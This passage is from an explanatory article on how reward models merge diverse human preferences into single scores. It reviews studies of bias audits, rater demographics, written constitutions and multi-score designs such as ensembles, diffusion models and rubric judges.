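| 0.4 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.62 | 0.92 |

Both models favor the same answers, but they appear to represent different groups. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to the answers to poll questions will seem closest to the groups whose members are most divided. Several reward models could have this fault, so finding the same order of groups across models doesn't prove that the models reflect those groups' views.

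Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes and found that these differed between models. Adding a description of a target group to the prompt didn't reliably move a model's scores towards that group's opinions.

Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score doesn't avoid the problem either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published results on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In one test, the models chose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of a short text. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). With only 24 models, the gender correlation is not clearly different from zero, so it doesn't show that higher-scoring models are worse on gender.

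The five leading models the researchers studied closely tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and professions. An average over all four categories can therefore be close to zero for a model with strong biases in opposite directions. Averaging in the audit hides these differences, just as merging several qualities into one score does.

Small changes to an audit can also alter its results. In a test of everyday moral judgement, one model picked the acceptable action 39% of the time when the prompt didn't explain the task, and over 99% of the time when it did. The researchers warn against treating score differences on that test as differences in ethical judgement.

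### Different raters, different scales

Audits of finished reward models can't show whether the raters caused a bias, because the underlying language model could already have had it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, and each person rated five of them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

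According to the paper, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages probably describe differences in odds rather than in the ratings themselves, because they come from a type of regression that normally estimates odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some level, 18% lower odds would make a man's chance about 45%.

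People within each group also disagreed. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 means perfect agreement. A score trained on one group's ratings would still merge many different opinions.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively.

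Choices about how to collect and combine the ratings had larger effects. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating of each response, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a two-point one. Part of both advantages may come from having more data. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered 1,761 responses, so taking a majority vote leaves at most a third as many examples, and the two-point version dropped all neutral ratings.

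A less toxic chatbot doesn't necessarily represent people better, since someone who saw nothing toxic in a response may dislike a chatbot that has learned to avoid such responses. The experiment shows that a technical decision, such as the number of points on a scale, can affect the outcome more than the choice of raters, but it doesn't show which outcome is fairer.

### Deciding by written principle

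Developers may have good reasons not to leave every question to raters, even representative ones. Suppose 70% of raters enjoy a joke that demeans a religious minority. A pooled score would reward the joke, and a larger or better-balanced sample would only measure the 70% more precisely. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged this problem and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences might deserve more weight. They also cited the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

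Written principles can also protect people whom no rater represents, such as the neighbour whose wifi a user wants to break into. People can read and criticise a principle before training begins, whereas nobody can tell from 233,319 comparisons what rule a reward model will learn. The two approaches can work together. For the grieving user, a principle might require the chatbot to respect any faith the user mentions, and raters could choose between two respectful replies.

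But someone has to write the principles. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, examined Claude, which Anthropic trains with a written constitution. He describes an earlier experiment in which about 1,000 people helped write a constitution, and the resulting model showed less bias than one trained on the researchers' version. However, the participants were all Americans living in the United States.

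Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries' answers differ widely. Claude's answers correlated most closely with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Libya came last (0.28). On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average.

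That last result is less striking because averages are rarely extreme. If half a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 10 is far from that average, even though half the population gave the same answer.

The study also can't show that the constitution caused the lean, because it includes no version of Claude trained without one. Pourdavood cites research that found similar leanings in several GPT models, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. The cause could be the text that all these models learned from. The results do show that a written constitution did not remove the lean.

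Stating a country in the prompt didn't remove it either. When Pourdavood reworded the same questions as requests for personal advice and added that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, Claude changed its tone somewhat but hardly changed its position. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A parent in Egypt whose son has just come out as gay may want advice that accounts for local risks, and Claude can give that advice without taking a different view of homosexuality.

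Principles also leave many decisions open because they can conflict. Candour and kindness, for example, conflict when someone asks for feedback on a bad poem. Anthropic tested twelve leading models from several companies on scenarios that forced a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. The models resolved the conflict differently in many of the scenarios.

Even a company's own principles can produce different results. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three versions of Claude. The researchers looked for values that tend to appear together and found four main contrasts, including warmth against rigour and deference against caution. The four contrasts explained 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

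Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and detailed explanation. The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart on deference and caution. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

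Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, even after the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore form different impressions of how good it was. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself labelled the values. Anthropic checked for bias between languages but couldn't fully rule it out.

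Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose these differences and doesn't yet know what causes them. Some may suit how people speak in each language, and others may have arisen because training worked less well in languages with less text. The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and Anthropic says deciding this would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak them.

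## Reward models that keep more than one number

Some reward models keep some of the information a single score loses, such as separate scores for each quality, a spread of possible scores, or a verdict on each of several written criteria. Others take a description of the user as input. All of these models still have to rank responses or train a chatbot, so they turn the extra information into one number. They differ in when this happens and in who decides how to do it.

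### Scores for separate qualities

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models at Nvidia on the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which raters had graded each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final layer of one model produced five numbers instead of one, and training minimised the squared difference between these numbers and the raters' grades.

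Ranking two responses that each have five scores requires a weight for each score. A higher correctness score is always better, so its weight is positive and only the size is uncertain. The weights for complexity and verbosity can be positive for some prompts and negative for others. For example, a nurse who asks about a drug may want technical detail that would confuse a worried parent.

The extra numbers did not improve the rankings. On RewardBench, the model with five outputs scored 92.4 and a model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best model in the paper, at 94.1, started from the helpfulness-only model and used an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. The separate grades can still help a developer see why a response scored badly.

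Scoring each quality separately can also still hide differences between people. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences. They then removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and another 22% on which disagreements averaged out to no preference. This made the data more consistent but removed many of the pairs that would have shown where people want different things.

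ArmoRM, another model from 2024, predicts 19 attributes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM's developers combined several public datasets into 569,000 examples, each with grades for only some of the attributes. A component called a gate merges the 19 predictions into one score. A gate can weight each prediction according to the prompt, but if it learns the weights from preference data, it will also learn whatever priorities those data contain.

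### Fixing the weights before training

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) analysed what developers give up by choosing the weights before training the chatbot. The two responses to the Ponzi question illustrate his argument. With equal weights, response A (helpfulness 1.0, safety 0.2) scores 0.60 and response B (helpfulness 0.3, safety 0.8) scores 0.55. If the chatbot is equally likely to give either response before training and the penalty is β = 0.01, it gives A 99.3% of the time after training.

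Suppose a school wants to use the chatbot and gives safety 70% of the weight. By the school's standard, A is worth 0.44 and B 0.65. The chatbot averages about 0.44, although it could have given B before training. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, it would still give B almost half the time and average 0.54.

Gans proves that some loss of this kind is certain if the two sets of weights favour different responses and the penalty is weak enough. He compares the trained chatbot with an ideal system that learns the weights first and then picks the best of all the responses the untrained model could give. A real system would have to generate many responses and score each one, which takes time and can miss the best one. Gans accepts that building the weights into the chatbot can be better when this search takes too much computation. He also proves that if the goal is fixed and the reward is accurate,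 training on that reward never lowers expected quality.

The result is theoretical, but it shows when separate scores are useful. If a gate merges 19 scores before training, the chatbot is tied to the gate's weights, just as it would be to an ordinary score. The school benefits only if the developers keep the scores separate until the chatbot answers, for example by generating several responses and using the school's weights to choose among them.

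### Preferences that go in circles

A different design drops the assumption that every response has a score of its own. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward model that gives each response 2k coordinates, two for each of k planes. In any one plane, it compares responses a and b with the formula

s(a, b) = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

Swapping the two responses, a and b, reverses the sign of each plane's result, a property called skew symmetry. The chance that people prefer a to b is σ(λ₁s₁ + … + λ_k s_k), where s₁ to s_k are the results from the planes and the weights λ₁ to λ_k depend on the prompt.

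With a single plane, all responses lie on a circle, and s is the sine of the angle between them. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn behind it. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a cycle:

| Response | Coordinates | Beats | s | Predicted share at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.50, −0.87) | B | 0.87 | 67% |
| B | (−0.50, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 67% |
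| C | (1.00, 0.00) | A | 0.87 | 67% |

These predictions match the two-to-one majorities in the earlier cycle of three poems, which Bradley-Terry scores couldn't represent.

To train a chatbot, Umer and colleagues generate eight responses to each prompt. In each plane, they average a response's results against the other seven, then normalise the averages within the group, as GRPO does with ordinary scores. They add up each response's normalised averages across the planes, weighted by λ, to get one number. The rest of the training works like GRPO.

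The cycle can disappear at this step. If the group contains A, B and C once each, every response wins once and loses once by the same amount, so all three averages are zero and the chatbot learns nothing from the comparison. If the group contains A twice and B and C once each, C's average is positive because it beats both copies of A, and B's is negative because it loses to both. C's reward therefore depends on what else the chatbot tends to write. Unlike a fixed score, this could discourage the chatbot from always giving the same response, but C would lose its advantage to B as C became more common.

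The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three planes and compared it with one trained by GRPO on a Bradley-Terry score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general instruction following and adjusts for response length, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's responses and the baseline won 41.9%, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. The new method also did better on three other tests.

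Cycles probably explain little of this gain, because a model with one plane can already represent a cycle and it reached only 44.2%. Most of the improvement came from going from one plane to three. Normalising each plane separately added about 4 points. Another 3.7 came from a controller that lowers a plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty when the differences between responses become concentrated in that plane. The baseline had also peaked earlier in training and was getting worse by the time of the comparison, so stopping it sooner would have narrowed the gap.

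Umer and colleagues also offer a proof that their method can reject a response that improves in one plane but worsens in the others, while a scalar reward must score it higher. But the proof covers only scalar rewards that already score that response higher. The method rejects the response when its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain, and a single score equal to the same weighted sum would reject it too. The experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof.

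### Several rankings in place of one

Some designs try to preserve disagreement between people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses to a prompt, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

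A small ensemble can achieve this only approximately. Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can represent splits of 60/40 and 100/0, but not 80/20. Their closest split is 20 points off, a squared error of 0.04. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, regardless of the number of people. They also prove that an ensemble can exclude reward models that disagree with nearly everyone and remain almost as well calibrated. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones.

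They tested this on four datasets, one of which used simulated opinions. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the split of opinion better than any single reward model could, but only because the researchers counted a single model's reward as a unanimous vote for the higher-scoring response. That gives a squared error of 0.16 on a pair where opinion splits 60/40, whereas Bradley-Terry scores that differ by 0.41 would predict the split correctly. The experiment therefore shows that several rankings describe opinion better than one ranking does, but not whether they describe it better than one set of scores.

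Developers can also train a separate chatbot on each reward model in the ensemble. They could then show a user several answers, merge the answers into one, let the user choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to its weight. Picking at random reproduces the variety of opinion, but it satisfies fewer users than always giving the answer the majority prefers.

Even perfectly calibrated reward models can misrepresent people's favourites. Suppose half of readers rank three poems A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so opinion on every pair splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward models with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B also split evenly on every pair. But a chatbot trained on the first model would write B, which no reader ranked first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule this out, and suggest asking people to rank more responses at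 once.

The researchers had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed considerably. The rankings must differ for the ensemble to represent different views, but random errors in weak reward models would also make them differ. The researchers did not train any chatbots.

### A spread of scores with several peaks

If half the raters give a joke 0 and the other half give it 4, the average is 2, a grade that nobody gave. Distributional preference learning predicts a standard deviation as well as an average, but its bell curve would still be highest at 2. Wang, He and colleagues' diffusion reward model can represent peaks at both 0 and 4. Like an image generator, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible set of grades remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets, which together approximate the distribution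 of human grades.

On responses that several people had rated, the model predicted the distribution of helpfulness ratings more closely than a baseline that gave the same distribution for every response. For correctness, the baseline did better on two of three measures. Separate peaks in the model's helpfulness distributions were an unreliable sign of disagreement. The model produced them for 63% of responses with both high and low human ratings for helpfulness, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point.

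To train a chatbot with the model, the researchers averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 attributes, giving each attribute equal weight. The joke that divides raters into 0s and 4s then gets the same reward as one that everyone gives a 2. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so this step is less flexible than a gate that varies them by prompt.

The chatbot trained this way scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test with 80 conversations. The new reward model took its language network from another reward model, and a chatbot trained on that model's ordinary score got 73.6. The difference is small, and it is not evidence that the shape of the distribution helped, because training used only the average.

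The shape of the distribution did help in some other tests. When the reward model skipped the 30% of cases in which its samples overlapped most, accuracy on the remaining cases rose by about 3 points on one benchmark and by 5 to 7 on another. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average, which penalises divisive responses, improved the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 points. The distribution seems more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for choosing a response automatically.

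### Criteria in writing

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, replaced the trained reward model with a general-purpose language model that follows written guidelines. For each pair of responses, the judge lists how they differ, writes criteria suited to those differences and gives each criterion a weight. It then compares the responses on one criterion at a time, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A separate calculation combines the results:

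s = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here v is the verdict on a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose one answer to a dosage question is much more accurate than another (2), slightly less clear (−1) and much less warm (−2). If accuracy, clarity and warmth have weights of 5, 2 and 1, the first answer wins with a score of 0.75, but with weights of 1, 2 and 3 it loses with a score of −1.

During training, the system compares each response with one other random response from the same group and uses s as the reward. It can also add or subtract points for rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. Because the judge writes new criteria for each pair, two responses may be scored on different criteria. One might earn 0.75 mainly for accuracy and another 0.5 mainly for warmth, but the first would not necessarily win if the judge compared them directly.

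The guidelines also came partly from pooled preferences. The researchers started with rules written by experts, then ran an automatic search that added, deleted and changed rules to better match about 2,000 human choices. This raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7. People can read the rules and object to them, which they can't do with the parameters of an ordinary reward model. But the search favours rules that predict what most raters chose, so the rules can still leave out the preferences of a minority. For particular fields, experts studied the errors and approved changes themselves.

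The 90.7 exceeds the 84.1 of a leading ordinary reward model, but the judge had 235 billion parameters and the ordinary model had 8 billion. A fairer comparison uses the same 8-billion-parameter language model for both:

| Benchmark | Open Rubric System | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| Human preferences, Chinese | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| RM-Bench | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 89.5 | 73.4 |

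The written criteria did much better on the last two benchmarks, which test sensitivity to small differences in content and to errors in reasoning, and slightly worse on the first two. Much of the shortfall on RewardBench 2 came from prompts with precise instructions, where the small judge scored only 26.9%.

Jia and colleagues also trained two chatbots from the same starting model and data, one with an ordinary reward model and one with the large judge and its written criteria. The chatbot trained with the judge averaged 71.3 across five tests, compared with 68.4 for the other. Most of the difference came from one test of how well a model judges writing. On a test of emotional understanding, the chatbot trained with the judge scored a point lower.

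### Scores that depend on the user

These designs all score a poem without information about which reader asked for it. If a reward model also receives a description of the reader, it can give the same poem a high score for one reader and a low score for another. Each score is still a single number, but it can represent one reader's taste rather than a combination of both.

Reward models are less accurate at predicting which response a person would prefer when given a lot of information about that person. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 288 user profiles by combining answers to the World Values Survey with preferences for length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They tested six models on choosing which of two responses a given user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time when given a full profile, including about 200 statements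 of values, but accuracy rose above 99% when models were given only the relevant statements.

The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given the relevant statements. The gap still shows that the models had trouble picking out those statements themselves. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. For a religious user who likes short answers, they might choose a short secular reply over a longer one that reflects her faith.

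Users can also state their wishes in the prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models take such wishes into account. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying qualities such as formality, detail and technical level. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that this response suited best. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 models on pairwise comparisons was an ordinary scalar reward model from the Skywork family:

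| Task | Chat | Safety | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two | 73.1% | 73.2% | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| Choose the best of four | 56.1% | 53.4% | 45.2% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first task and 25% on the second. The model could evidently adapt one score to different wishes, but it often failed, especially on writing and reasoning prompts. The reasoning prompts were about maths and code, and all four responses were correct, so the model had to judge which explanation suited the user. The safety figures are weak evidence about dangerous requests, because Zhou and Li excluded refusals and used requests that only sounded harmful. Language models wrote the prompts, so the wishes in them may be clearer than those of real users.

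A reward model that predicted each user's preferences perfectly would still leave out other people's interests, such as those of a neighbour whose wifi the user wants to break into.

### One update and one answer

These designs postpone the choice of weights or give it to someone else, but they don't remove it. An update during training makes a response either more likely or less likely. If the accuracy score favours a response and the warmth score counts against it, the developer needs a rule for how strongly each affects the update. Even adding the two scores means choosing equal weights.

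| Design | Where it produces one number or one answer | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores with a gate | Before training the chatbot | The gate |
| Comparisons in several planes | At each update | A learned component and a controller |
| Calibrated ensemble | When the chatbot answers | Raters' split of opinion, or the user's choice |
| Diffusion model | After sampling the grades | The developers, who chose equal weights |
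| Written criteria | After comparing each pair | A judge that follows written guidelines |
| Scores for a described user | Inside the reward model | Training data and the user's description |

The ensemble keeps different views separate the longest, because each reward model can train its own chatbot. But each reward model still merges accuracy, warmth and other qualities into one score, and someone has to decide which chatbot answers. A user who asks for a poem can be shown one from each of three chatbots and choose for herself, but for a dosage question, three different figures would be worse than one correct figure.

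Making the choice later makes a system easier to adjust. The school could raise the weight on safety without retraining the chatbot, as long as the system generates several responses and keeps their scores separate. A doctor who finds that a judge penalises blunt medical answers could change the written guideline. Comparisons in several planes offer less of this benefit. A developer can inspect their weights, but training determines what each plane measures, so it is hard to tell whether a weight of 0.8 is too high. Umer and colleagues could give only rough descriptions of their three planes, such as factual accuracy against fluency.

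General Preference Reinforcement Learning reports the largest improvement in a trained chatbot, and the Open Rubric System has the most direct evidence that written criteria can replace an ordinary score in training. Both rely on benchmarks and AI judges, so neither shows that people were better served. Better data may matter more than a richer output. On the benchmarks the diffusion researchers used, their model averaged 66.2, while an ordinary scalar model of similar size, trained by others on far more data, averaged 76.9.

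A more direct test would be a trial like Meta's experiment with Love reactions, in which users received chatbots trained with different rewards. The trial would also need to ask users what they wanted and report results for each group, because the average could rise while people with less common preferences got worse answers.
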